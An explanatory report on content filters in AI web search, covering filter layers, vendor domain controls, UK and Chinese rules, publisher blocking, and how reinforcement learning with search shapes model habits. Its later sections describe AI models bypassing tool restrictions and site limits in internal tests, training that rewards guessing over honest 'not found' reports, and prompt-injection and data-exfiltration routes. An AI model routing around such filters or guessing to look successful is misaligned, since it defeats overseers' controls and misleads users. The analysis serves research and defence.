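# Content filters on AI web search: what they block, how they shape what a model learns, and what they cost in knowledge

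## What is a content filter on an AI's web search, and where does it act?

A content filter on an AI system's web search is any rule or program that determines which web material the system may read. Some filters are lists, either a blocklist of sites the system may not read or an allowlist of the only sites it may read. Others are classifiers, models that score a page, query or answer for a property such as hazardous content. The system's operator can then set a threshold and remove anything that scores above it. Filters act on the searches that AI systems make during training, during testing and while answering the public. They block material ranging from malware to the answer keys for the tests.

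A search passes through several stages, and a different filter can act at each one, using different information. Knowing where a model's knowledge is stored helps explain what each filter can achieve.

### Training, context and weights

The AI systems in this report are large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. A model's learning is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer has the model predict each next piece of an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct next piece more probable. The model retains whatever helped with prediction, including a great many facts and sometimes whole passages, but it doesn't keep a library of the pages.

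Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems or research questions, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Some of these tasks come with a search tool, so a model may have run many searches before any customer uses it. The weights normally stay fixed in deployment, when the public uses the model, and in most tests.

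The context is the text available to the model while it answers, including the user's question, the conversation so far and any pages that a search has brought in. Retrieval means fetching outside text and adding it to the context. A model that learned the antidote to a pesticide in pretraining can name it without a search, while a model that didn't can name it if the context includes a hospital's page that gives the antidote, but will need such a page again in the next conversation.

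Commercial search tools rely on this division. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for the search feature in its Claude models, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is recent, changing or outside its training data, and answers without searching when it draws on established facts.

A filter on pretraining text and a filter on search results have different effects, even if both use the same blocklist. The pretraining filter removes knowledge that the model would otherwise have in every conversation. In deployment, the search filter keeps a page out of one conversation but doesn't change the weights, so the model still knows what it learned in training. During RL with a search tool, a search filter can affect both the context and the weights, because pages enter the context during an attempt and the score then changes the weights.

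### One search, step by step

Suppose a farm worker has spilled an organophosphate insecticide on his arms, and a colleague asks an assistant how to treat the poisoning. Three pages match the assistant's search. The first, from a hospital, lists the symptoms, the antidote and the doses. The second is a chemistry forum thread that begins with antidotes and moves on to how one might make more toxic relatives of the compound. The third is a malware site whose owner copied the hospital's text word for word to draw visitors.

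The search begins with a query. In the fastest search mode that Microsoft documents for its Azure cloud service, the system forwards the user's words; in the slower modes, the model writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again. A query check is a program that scores a query before it goes out and stops it if the score is too high. The query gives the program very little information. Nerve agents belong to the same chemical family as these insecticides, so a crude check for the word "organophosphate" would end the search, and the colleague would never get the hospital's page. This is over-blocking, the removal of harmless or useful material by mistake. A more discerning check would pass the query, but all three pages could still be retrieved, because a check on the query can't distinguish between pages that haven't been retrieved yet.

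The query goes to an index, a stored catalogue of pages that a search engine has already visited. The search can return only pages in the index, so whoever builds the index is filtering, even if they don't call it that. If the search company has spotted the malware site and removed it from the index, the search won't return it. The forum thread probably stays, because it doesn't harm visitors' computers.

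How much a search relies on the index depends on the type of search. Live web search contacts outside search providers or websites when the request is made, while offline search uses stored copies of pages without contacting the sites. OpenAI's *Web search* documents a tool that gives customers a similar choice: access is live by default, but setting `external_web_access` to false limits the tool to cached and indexed results.

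Domain lists act next, on the list of results. A blocklist entry for the forum removes the thread and every harmless thread on the same site. An allowlist is stricter and can easily be too narrow. OpenAI's sample code for a medical question allows five domains: PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, and those of the World Health Organization and two US health agencies, the CDC and the FDA. That list would exclude the hospital as well as the forum and the malware site.

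Google offers a different type of filter at the same point. Customers using the tool described in Google Cloud's *EnterpriseWebSearch* can choose a confidence level, and the tool then drops sites that Google rates as malicious with at least that much confidence. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* lists six settings, from "low and above" to "only extremely high". The lowest would remove the malware site on slight suspicion, and presumably some innocent sites too. The highest would remove it only if Google were nearly certain it was malicious. The forum thread should pass at any setting, since the score measures only whether an address is malicious, not whether the page discusses chemistry.

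Search results can include some of a page's text, but the system usually has to fetch the page to read all of it. A fetch rule governs which addresses it may open. Under the rule in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as in a user's message or earlier search results. All three pages came up as results, so the rule allows all three. If the domain list had removed the forum from the results, the rule would also prevent Claude from reaching the thread by guessing its address.

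Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, adds its own check, described in Anthropic's *Data usage*. Before fetching a page, the program sends the hostname (the site's name, without the rest of the address) to Anthropic, which compares it with its safety blocklist. This check would block the malware site if Anthropic had listed it. The check can only pass or refuse a whole site, because Anthropic receives neither the full address nor the page's text. Users can switch the check off.

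Below the fetch, a network restriction can also act as a filter. It is a firewall or proxy (a relay for traffic) that permits connections only to certain hosts, and unlike a search tool's settings, it can cover every program on the machine. It would block a direct connection to the forum or the malware site if their hosts weren't permitted, but the forum's text could still arrive through a permitted search provider that holds a copy.

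A page classifier can score a page's text after it is retrieved and before it enters the model's context. It is the only filter described so far that works on the page's content. It suits the forum thread best, because the discussion of toxic relatives raises the thread's score and the classifier blocks it while leaving the rest of the forum available. The hospital's page should pass, although a low threshold could block it too, since it names the same compounds. The malware site would get the same score as the hospital's page because it has the same text. The site's problems are in its code and ownership, which a classifier trained on hazardous prose does not examine.

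Two features of Anthropic's tools act at the same point but aren't safety filters. With dynamic filtering, Claude writes and runs code that discards irrelevant search results before they reach the context. Anthropic presents this as a way to save tokens, the small units of text by which it charges. It would be a poor safeguard against the model, because the model writes the code itself. The fetch tool also has an optional length limit, which controls cost. Anthropic estimates that a typical research paper in PDF form is about 125,000 tokens long, and its sample settings use a limit of 100,000, so the tool would cut off roughly the last fifth of the paper, including the doses if they were in an appendix.

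The last filter is an answer check, which can score the model's draft before the user receives it. If the forum thread got past the earlier filters and the draft repeats the chemistry, the check can block it. It can also block chemistry that came from the model's weights, which filters on queries, sites or pages can't do. But the check runs only after the thread has been in the model's context. If somebody had planted instructions to the model in the thread (an attack known as prompt injection), the model might have followed them with another tool before it started writing the answer.

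This whole process can repeat many times. Anthropic says a single-fact question takes one to three searches and comparative research takes ten or more. A later query may return a page that an earlier one missed, so each filter has to work on every search.

### The domain controls that customers can set

Developers document the domain lists more fully than the other layers because customers set them. Google Cloud's *Google Search tool* describes a second Google product with such lists, a search tool for people who build agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps). The limits differ more than one might expect.

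| Tool | Allowed domains | Blocked domains | Both at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, web search | Yes; no fixed number given | Yes; no fixed number given | No, the request fails |
| OpenAI, web search | Up to 100 | Up to 100 | Described as alternatives, but the sample code sets both |
| Microsoft, web search on Azure | Up to 100 | Yes; no number given | The sample code sets both |
| Google Cloud, enterprise web search | No such setting | Up to 2,000 by default | Does not arise |
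| Google Cloud, search tool for agents | Up to 20 "preferred" domains | Up to 2,000 | Yes, and the exclusion prevails |

According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, an entry for a site on a blocklist or allowlist also covers its subdomains, and it may include a path to single out one part of the site. Paths work only for search. In the fetch tool, an entry with a path never matches anything. If an operator blocks only the synthesis board of the chemistry forum, the board will disappear from search results, but Claude can still fetch a thread from it when a user pastes in the address. On an allowlist, the same entry would not let the fetch tool open any pages, even those on the board.

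Some settings also work in one version of a product but not in another. OpenAI still accepts an older preview version of its search tool that does not support domain filters. That version also ignores the switch for offline mode, so a customer who asks for cached pages gets live ones. Google marks both the excluded domains and the malicious-site threshold as unsupported in its Gemini API, the interface that many outside programmers use. Anthropic warns that an address with a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin letter can bypass a domain filter while looking identical to a human reader.

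Except for Google's threshold, these controls filter pages only by address. They match the site's name and, in Anthropic's search tool, a path if the operator adds one. Anthropic and OpenAI list no search tool settings for scoring a query, a page's text or an answer. If a developer runs classifiers to do this scoring, it chooses the thresholds, and a customer who wants different thresholds has to build its own classifiers.

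### Limiting what a model reads and limiting what it does

People use "blocking web access" for two aims that need separate measures. One is to limit what a model reads, so that the forum's chemistry never enters its context. The other is to limit what it can do to outside systems, so that it can't attack the hospital's server or send a patient's records to a stranger. An agent could still damage the hospital's server even though the hospital's page is fine for it to read.

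Filters on reading and limits on acting are easy to confuse because fetching a page also sends data out. After a prompt injection, a model that handles private files could put their contents into a web address and fetch it. Anthropic gives this as the reason Claude may not construct its own addresses. The rule is meant to limit acting, though it also restricts which pages Claude can read.

A domain list on a search tool restricts only that tool. Many agents also work in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where they can run programs, and those programs can download pages without using the search tool. For this reason, Anthropic has Claude Code block curl and wget, two common download commands, by default. For sandboxes it hosts, Anthropic offers a "limited" network mode, which allows access only to listed hosts, and an "unrestricted" mode, which allows access to everything outside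 a general safety blocklist. In unrestricted mode, an agent whose search tool excludes the chemistry forum could still fetch the thread with a few lines of code, unless the safety blocklist covered it. In limited mode, any host that the operator adds so that the web tools can read it also becomes accessible to the sandbox's programs.

Network rules also leave gaps in controlling what an agent reads. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, cautions that its network filter restricts which domains a process can connect to but doesn't inspect the traffic. Allowing GitHub, the code-sharing site, allows anything that any user has put there, and agents could also use the site to carry data out. Some searches don't use the local network. Anthropic notes that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services run the search inside the call to the model, so a firewall around the customer's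 own machine has no separate search traffic to block.

Full network isolation achieves both aims. If neither the model nor its tools can connect to outside systems, the model cannot open live pages, attack outside systems or leak information to them. Offline search makes isolation workable for tasks that need the web, and Anthropic and OpenAI decided in October 2026 to take internal testing and frontier training off the live web. However, if the stored collection used for offline search contains a copy of the forum thread, the model can read it as easily as it could online, so someone still needs to filter the index.

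## What do the filters block, and who decides?

People use filters to remove nine broad kinds of material, for very different reasons. An image of child abuse is illegal to show to anyone. A newspaper article may be accurate and harmless, but its owner may refuse to let AI companies use it. The answer key to a test is harmful only while a model is taking that test.

Legislators, search providers, publishers, AI developers and the businesses that deploy a model decide what the filters block. Some of their rules are public. *Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026), a consolidated draft from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, sets out what search services should do about illegal material. China's rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public include a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Google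 Cloud documents the safety filters in Agent Search, a tool businesses use to build their own search assistants.

| Material | Reason for removing it | Example | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Showing it can be a crime or breach a legal duty | Ofcom recommends removing listed addresses of child sexual abuse material from results | Legislators and regulators |
| Sexual and violent content | Often lawful, but out of place in a school or an office | The SafeSearch filter that Google Cloud offers covers pornography, violence and gore | The deploying business, with the search provider's filter |
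| Malware and phishing | The page may infect a computer or steal a password | Google Cloud lets customers set a phishing threshold | The search provider; the business picks the setting |
| Hidden instructions to the model | The text may take over the model's next action | The Standardization Administration of China requires monitoring of inputs for injection attacks | AI developers |
| Dual-use biology, chemistry and cyber material | The same facts help a doctor or defender and an attacker | Anthropic has tested a classifier that removes weapons information from pretraining text | AI developers |
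| Unreliable sources | The model may repeat their errors | OpenAI's sample allowlist of five medical domains | The deploying business |
| Copyrighted or paywalled pages | The owner refuses, or wants payment | A site's robots.txt file turns away an AI crawler | Publishers |
| Test answers | The model could copy an answer it should work out | A tester blocks pages that reproduce the test's questions | AI developers and testers |
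| Politically banned content | The state forbids it | The Standardization Administration of China lists incitement to overthrow the socialist system | Legislators |

Malware attacks the reader's computer, whereas hidden instructions target the model reading the page. They are ordinary text, perhaps in white letters on a white background, that a person won't notice but a model may follow. A scanner that looks for malicious code would not detect them.

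Dual-use material is probably the hardest to define, because the harm depends on who is reading. An account of how ransomware spread through a hospital's network helps engineers defend other hospitals, but it may help attackers about as much. Legislators can't easily list such pages, so developers tend to choose the threshold for blocking them.

Reliability is also difficult to put into a rule. For services such as medical and financial information, the Standardization Administration of China lists content "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception" as a risk. That could include a correct finding that most people reject.

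A page can belong to several kinds at once. A pirated copy of a virology paper is a copyright problem for the journal and possibly a dual-use problem for the developer. If the pirate site also spreads malware, the search provider has its own reason to drop the page. Any of the three can keep the paper from the model, and the other two may never learn that it was there.

### When UK law treats a chatbot as a search service

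The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 places duties on search services. Ofcom, the regulator, told companies in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) that a generative AI tool counts as a search service if it lets people search more than one website or database. That includes AI features on existing search engines and standalone chatbots that bring in live results. Ofcom's example is a chatbot that answers a health question with results from health advice sites and patient forums.

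Many chatbots, then, come under the Act because of their search tool. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if its users can't interact with one another, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. A company that adds web search to such a chatbot takes on legal duties, even though the model's weights haven't changed. It might avoid these duties by letting the chatbot search only the company's own website. Switching from live pages to stored copies probably wouldn't help, because conventional search engines also answer from a stored index.

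A search service has to assess the risk of users coming across harmful content, take proportionate steps against it, and give users an easy way to report illegal material and material harmful to children. Ofcom can fine companies that fail to do this. The duties apply wherever the company is based, but cover only the service's operation and users in the UK.

The codes turn the duties on illegal content into specific measures. A company that adopts the recommended measures counts as complying. If it chooses others, it must keep a record of them and have particular regard to freedom of expression and privacy. Under one measure, which applies to every search service, a company that has reason to suspect a result is illegal should review it and, if it is illegal, remove it or rank it lower. Ranking it lower protects people because they seldom read far down a list. It may protect less when a model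 reads the results, because a model can easily read many pages of them.

Ofcom's existing code also recommends that all general search services, which cover the web at large, remove addresses on a list of known child sexual abuse material. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) would add a recommendation that large services use hash matching to find intimate images shared without consent. A hash is a digital fingerprint calculated from the image, so it can identify a copy posted at a new address, which an address list would miss. The hash-matching measure was still a proposal in June 2026.

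All of these duties protect users, so they seem not to apply to searches that a model runs inside a developer's training system, where the public doesn't see the results.

The Act also leaves out chatbots that answer only from their weights and don't let users share content. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the two ministers called its application to generative AI uneven for this reason. They proposed letting the government use regulations to bring in the remaining services and require them to reduce the risk from illegal AI-generated content. The bill became law as the Crime and Policing Act on 29 April 2026, and MLex reported in *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) that chatbots were set to come under the rules on illegal content. That Act also gives companies 48 hours to take down intimate images after being notified. Those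 who fail to comply face personal criminal liability, as the law firm Osborne Clarke noted in *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026).

In July 2026 the UK government estimated that most of the chatbots popular with children were already covered by rules requiring their operators to act on illegal content and on content harmful to children, such as instructions for eating disorders. It promised to bring in rules for the rest quickly, but the new duties on illegal material were still only planned when Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* appeared that November.

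### China's limit on unlawful material in a training source

The Chinese standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its filtering rules start much earlier in a model's development than the British ones, when the provider chooses which sites to collect training data from. Before collecting from a source, the provider must check a random sample of it. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. After collecting, the provider samples the data again and may not train on it if it exceeds the same limit.

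A source can be a single domain name, so the limit applies to whole sites. If 400 pages of a 10,000-page forum contain banned material, the provider may collect the forum and then filter out those pages. If 600 do, it must not collect any of the forum, including the 9,400 pages without banned material.

The result also depends partly on chance, because the clause sets no sample size. Suppose a provider checks 100 pages from a site where the true share of banned material is 4 per cent. About one time in five, the sample will contain six or more bad pages, and the provider will reject a site that is within the limit. A larger sample would make that mistake rarer.

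Once a source has passed, providers must filter all the training data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and spot checks by people. In the standard's reference method for an assessment, assessors draw at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and examine them by hand. At least 96 per cent must be clean, which allows 160 failures in 4,000. Automatic checks cover at least a tenth of the data, and 98 per cent of what they check must be clean, presumably because keywords and classifiers miss some of what a person would notice.

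The term "illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 risks in four groups. The political group includes subversion of state power, separatism and harm to the "national image", as well as terrorism, pornography and false and harmful information. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and harm to individuals, including defamation and breaches of privacy. The keyword library must have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each risk in the political group and at least 100 for each form of discrimination. Providers must update it at least weekly.

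A heading such as "harming the national image" does not make clear whether it covers an accurate report of official corruption. Each provider has to write its own criteria for telling the risks apart in the questions it uses to test a model's answers, so companies decide much of what the headings cover. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek also helped draft the standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

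The standard requires providers to test their models on at least 500 questions that the models should refuse and, to catch models that refuse too much, at least 500 that they should answer. The second set must include at least 20 questions each on China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". A model that refused every question about Chinese politics would therefore do badly on the test.

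These rules apply differently to searches made during training and searches made by a deployed model. The filtering duty covers "training data", defined as all data that serve directly as input for training. A provider that follows links and trains on the linked pages must treat them as data it collected itself, so the duty arguably covers pages that a model fetches and learns from during RL. A page that a deployed model retrieves for one answer isn't training data, but the answer counts as generated content, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be free of the listed risks. Providers must also screen what users type and suspend service to people who repeatedly enter banned material.

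It is less clear how strictly anyone enforces this. *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), a catalogue entry from a seller of Chinese standards, classes the document as "recommended". But the Standardization Administration of China intends it to support the filing and registration of AI services, so companies that want to register have good reason to follow it. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the stricter measures are easy to enforce, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

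### How publishers refuse AI crawlers

Publishers decide which crawlers, the programs that visit sites and copy their pages, to refuse. The oldest way to refuse one is with robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on the site that names crawlers and lists the parts of the site each should stay out of. Developers often run separate crawlers for separate purposes. OpenAI, for instance, uses GPTBot to gather training data and OAI-SearchBot for its search index. A newspaper could refuse GPTBot and admit OAI-SearchBot, so that ChatGPT could find and link to its articles without OpenAI training on them.

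A robots.txt file can't stop a program from downloading a page, so it works only if the crawler's operator chooses to respect it. Developers disagree about whether the file should apply when a user asks an assistant to open a particular page, because that is more like a person using a browser than a crawler collecting a site.

China's standard makes the request binding, so providers may not collect pages that a site has closed to crawlers through robots.txt or another technical restriction. An assessor takes at least 1,000 items that the provider collected itself, picks 100 of them and looks for any that the provider was not allowed to collect. The provider fails if there is even one. This is stricter than the 96 per cent pass mark for banned content, but the sample is small. If 1 per cent of the collected items were off limits, the check would still miss the problem about 37 per cent of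 the time.

Publishers who don't want to rely on crawlers to comply voluntarily can block them through a content-delivery network, a company whose servers stand between a website and its visitors. The network receives each request first and can refuse to send the page if it recognises a crawler by its declared name, network address or behaviour. In July 2025, Cloudflare, one of the largest of these companies, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. A crawler disguised as an ordinary browser may still get through, and a strict rule can block programs that the publisher would have welcomed.

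A licence lets a publisher open its pages to one developer, usually for money, while refusing the rest. The terms can treat training on an archive differently from showing extracts in search answers. In China, a provider that buys training data needs a valid contract and must review the seller's commitments on the data's source, quality and safety. If the seller can't give these commitments, the provider must not use the data.

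Publishers can refuse access to a page without objecting to anything in it. A reliable medical journal may be closed to a model while a site that copies and garbles its findings stays open. The publishers that refuse are not a random sample of the web, so the pages that remain are a skewed sample too.

### Settings that search companies share with their customers

In Agent Search, Google Cloud and the deploying business share the decision about blocking sexual and violent material. Google provides a filter, SafeSearch, which the business can switch on or off. Google acknowledges in its documentation that some customers need a wide range of information, including explicit material, and that the filter isn't fully accurate. SafeSearch is available for public websites but not for a company's private documents.

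Turning SafeSearch off doesn't remove every restriction. Google separately checks the tool's summaries and filters out derogatory, sexually explicit, toxic or violent text, whatever the SafeSearch setting. Suppose a charity that supports victims of domestic violence turns SafeSearch off so that its staff can find court reports. The search may return the reports, but the summary could be empty or a generic reply. If the cause is a suspected policy violation, the charity's software receives a code giving the reason, but staff will see that reason only if the charity's developers choose to display it.

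The business also chooses how confident Google must be that a site is malicious before the filter blocks it. Google Cloud calls this setting "PhishBlockThreshold". The name suggests that the main concern is pages that trick people into giving up passwords. The business can't change how Google rates a site.

Domain lists give the business the most freedom, because it doesn't have to give a reason for its choices. A hospital can use a blocklist to keep out quack remedies, but a retailer could use one to keep competitors' shops out of an assistant's answers, and the customer would see no sign of it.

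### The lists that developers and contractors keep

Developers publish very little about their own blocklists. Anthropic, for example, doesn't give customers the entries on its safety blocklists for Claude Code and for the sandboxes it hosts. Outsiders therefore can't count the harmless sites on such a list, or tell whether a site is there for malware, copyright or some other reason.

There are arguments for keeping blocklists secret. A published list of weapons pages would help anyone who wanted to build a weapon find instructions, and the owners of malware sites would learn when to move. But a developer could still publish its criteria, the number of sites blocked under each heading and a way to appeal, without naming any dangerous pages. UK law already requires a little of this. Under Ofcom's codes, every search service should publish a statement about its protections against illegal content,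 and a company may use the statement to identify the kinds of content it acts on.

One set of lists became public by accident in July 2025 because Surge AI, a company that hires gig workers to prepare training data, had left a spreadsheet in an open Google Drive folder. Tom's Guide reported in *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, following a story in Business Insider, that the spreadsheet named more than 120 sites that workers could use while helping to train Claude and more than 50 that they were to avoid. The approved sites included Harvard University, Bloomberg, the Mayo Clinic and the US National Institutes of Health. The barred sites included the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, Reddit, Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley.

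One list approves Harvard and the other bars Stanford, which reliability can't easily explain. Tom's Guide thought the most likely motive was licensing or copyright, and noted that Reddit was suing Anthropic for allegedly misusing data. This is a guess, but it fits the names on the lists. For example, the Wall Street Journal's owner, News Corp, had licensed its journalism to OpenAI in 2024, but that licence gives no rights to a contractor working on Claude.

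The lists applied to workers who wrote prompts and answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training moves a model towards the answers that people prefer. They didn't determine which pages Claude could open in a search. If the workers could draw on the Mayo Clinic but not on Wiley's journals, that difference could affect their answers and, through training, the model's weights, even without a filter on what the model itself could read. The lists alone are not enough to judge how large that effect was, or whether there was one.

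Anthropic told Business Insider that it had no knowledge of the list and that its contractor had reportedly drawn it up independently. If so, someone outside the company decided which sources could inform Claude's training, and Anthropic could not have disclosed that filter.

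## Does a model learn from the pages it finds by searching?

In ordinary use, a deployed model doesn't learn from the pages it finds, because its weights stay fixed while it reads. Reinforcement learning with a search tool does change the weights, but it mostly teaches the model how to search rather than what the pages contain. The model can still learn some page content this way, and its search habits depend on what the filter let it find during training.

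### How Search-R1 trains a model to search

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a training method that several later studies build on. They started with two open Qwen2.5 models, with about 3 billion and 7 billion weights. The models searched offline, using a tool that returned three passages per query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

Each attempt starts with a question and an instruction to reason first and to search if knowledge is missing. To search, the model writes a query between two markers. The software detects the closing marker, runs the query and pastes the retrieved passages into the context. The model then continues writing and may search again. The attempt ends when the model writes an answer between another pair of markers or reaches its action limit. A program compares the answer with a reference answer and gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.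 The program doesn't score the queries, the sources or the reasoning.

Training then adjusts the weights to make this quantity as large as possible:

average score − β × drift

The average covers many questions and attempts. Drift (technically, the KL divergence) measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference copy, and β sets how heavily drift counts. The drift term discourages large changes to the model that improve the score only slightly. The search engine stays the same throughout.

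After this training, the larger model averaged 0.431 across seven sets of questions. The untrained model averaged 0.304 when given passages from a single search on the question, and a model trained by RL on the same questions without a search tool averaged 0.276. The training questions came from only two of the seven sets, but the trained model beat single-search retrieval on the other five as well. This is decent evidence that it learned how to search, because memorised answers to the training questions would have helped little on the other five.

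### Why training leaves out the retrieved text

By the end of an attempt, the context holds both the model's own writing and passages from Wikipedia. Jin and colleagues apply a mask that marks each token the model wrote with a 1 and each retrieved token with a 0. Training computes its adjustment and the drift term only from the tokens marked 1. The passages stay in the context, so they still influence what the model writes next, but training doesn't push the model to write the passages themselves.

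Suppose an attempt contains 150 tokens from the model and 600 from retrieved passages. Without the mask, four-fifths of the tokens used to adjust the model would be text it didn't write. Training on that text wouldn't help the model search. A good score would make it more likely to generate all three passages from each search, including irrelevant ones, and a bad score would make it less likely to generate accurate passages.

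The 7-billion-weight model averaged 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it, a considerable difference. That comparison covers one model and one training algorithm, but other researchers have also adopted the mask.

The mask was meant to keep training stable. It also limits how much page text the model memorises, but it would be a poor safety filter, because the model is still trained on everything it writes about a page. If the model reads a hospital's page, names the antidote and scores 1, training makes that answer more likely. The page is in the context during this training, so the model is mainly rewarded for using the page. Some of the effect may carry over to the same question when the page is absent.

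### What the model learns about searching

The simplest habit a model learns is when to search. During roughly the first 100 training steps in Search-R1, the model's responses got shorter as it dropped filler. After that, it called the search engine more and more often, and its scores rose substantially. Training didn't reward searching directly, but attempts that searched were more likely to end in a correct answer, so training made searching more likely.

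Developers can also reward the wording of a query directly. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on live web search and wanted it to use search operators such as `site:`, which restricts results to one domain. The reward depended mostly on the correctness of the answer, but a well-formatted attempt that scored zero for its answer still received 0.1 if any of its queries contained an operator. The use of operators rose from 10 to 75 per cent.

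Answers improved much less. A judge model scored the system 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points higher than DeepResearcher, another model trained on live search, on four sets of questions. Training can evidently instil a strong habit about sources without making answers much more accurate. The developers also instructed the model to favour trusted domains, such as wikipedia.org and gov.cn, so training may teach it their opinion of which sites deserve trust as well as the use of search operators.

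Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make it less safe. In *SafeSearch* (unrelated to Google's filter of the same name), Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) gave harmful requests to models with and without search. The search agents produced harmful output up to twice as often as the same models without search, and up to three times as often after training that rewarded only correct answers. The researchers then added rewards for safe and helpful final answers, along with a reward at the end of each search query that was positive if a judge model rated the query safe and negative if it didn't. Harmful output from their 7-billion-parameter model fell by more than 90 per cent, and the model answered questions about as well as the agent trained only for correctness.

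The query reward trains the model to avoid certain searches, so it may need fewer external blocks. This training can fail on an unfamiliar request, but an external check could still stop the query.

Knowing when to stop searching is also a habit, and a model trained on clean material may learn it badly. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested three search agents on collections in which pages repeating a claim, or "echoes", competed with the primary evidence. With one echo, the agents reached the primary evidence in 53 to 72 per cent of attempts. With eight, they reached it in only 20 to 31 per cent, because the echoes filled the top results and the agents stopped searching. The agents weighed the evidence well when they had it. A clean training collection contains no questions on which searching past repeated claims helps, so training on it does not reward that habit.

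Filters affect all of these habits because training can only reward the model for using pages that the filter lets through. If a developer blocks a specialist medical site throughout training, searches aimed at that site will return nothing, and the model will probably learn to stop making them. It might then neglect the site in deployment, even when a customer has allowed it.

### Four attempts at a question with a blocked answer

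A filter can also make the answer to a training question impossible to find. Suppose the question is which of a company's four factories closed first, and the only source is a local newspaper whose site the filter blocks. The model makes four attempts, and its searches find nothing each time. In three attempts it admits that it failed to find the answer, and each scores 0. In the fourth it names a factory at random and happens to be right, which scores 1.

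Search-R1 used the PPO algorithm for its main results but also tested GRPO, a related algorithm that is easier to follow by hand. GRPO gives each attempt an advantage, which is its score minus the average score of its group. Training then makes the text of that attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

The mean score here is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.25. Each honest attempt has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, and the guess has 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. Training therefore makes the model less likely to admit failure and more likely to guess. Implementations usually also divide by the standard deviation of the scores, which changes the advantages to about −0.58 and +1.73. The signs stay the same, so training still favors guessing.

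If the fourth attempt had named the wrong factory, all four scores would be 0, so the mean and every advantage would also be 0, and the model would learn nothing from that group. Over many such questions, lucky guesses push the model towards guessing, because wrong guesses aren't penalized in groups where every attempt scores 0.

This can change only if honest reports get their own score. The table shows different scores for "not found", with three honest attempts and one guess in every case.

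| Score for "not found" | Score for the guess | Group mean | Advantage of each "not found" | Advantage of the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (right) | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| 0 | 0 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 (right) | 0.625 | −0.125 | +0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0 (wrong) | 0.375 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| 1 | 0 (even if right) | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

If "not found" scores 0.5, a lucky guess still scores above the average for its group. But with four factories to choose from, a guess is wrong three times out of four, so its average advantage is 0.25 × 0.375 − 0.75 × 0.375, or about −0.19, and training now favours the honest report. In general, training favours guessing when the chance of being right is greater than the score for "not found", so if that score is 0, any chance of being right is enough.

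The last row reverses the original lesson completely, but it works only if the developer knows that the filter has blocked the answer. Giving 0.5 for "not found" on every question doesn't require the developer to know this, but it can discourage searching. A model that could find the answer to a hard question 40 per cent of the time, after a long search, would score better on average by giving up at once. Before training begins, the developer could instead run the filter over the pages known to contain each answer, then either drop the questions it has made impossible or mark "not found" as their correct answer.

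Experiments match the arithmetic. *EchoSpec* deleted the evidence for some questions from the searchable collection, much as a filter would, and trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model with Search-R1. Before training, the model declined to answer 47 per cent of these questions. Within 100 training steps, that figure fell to between 3 and 14 per cent across three runs. The Search-R1 team's released model also declined 5 to 15 percentage points less often than its starting model on all seven ordinary question sets.

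These are small models, and a frontier developer may well use richer rewards, but the incentive is common. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), developers train the leading search agents mostly with rewards that depend on whether the final answer matches the reference. The paper's own formulation allows "not enough information" as a final output, but allowing it won't be enough to teach a model to abstain if it scores the same as a wrong answer.

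### When training rewards a way around the filter

On the fourth attempt, the model might instead reach the newspaper's page by a route the filter's designer hadn't intended, and report the answer it finds there. It would still score 1 and have the same advantage of +0.75, because the scorer checks only the answer. Training would then have rewarded the model for treating the filter as an obstacle. This habit could last longer than guessing, since a workaround that succeeds once may succeed nearly every time.

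Anthropic acknowledged a problem of this kind in October 2026, in the report that announced its wider cutoff of live internet access. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company was removing or fixing training environments (tasks with their tools and scoring) that reward models for working around tool restrictions. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) adds that Anthropic described most of the behaviour it had found as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, such as a question whose only source is blocked by a filter.

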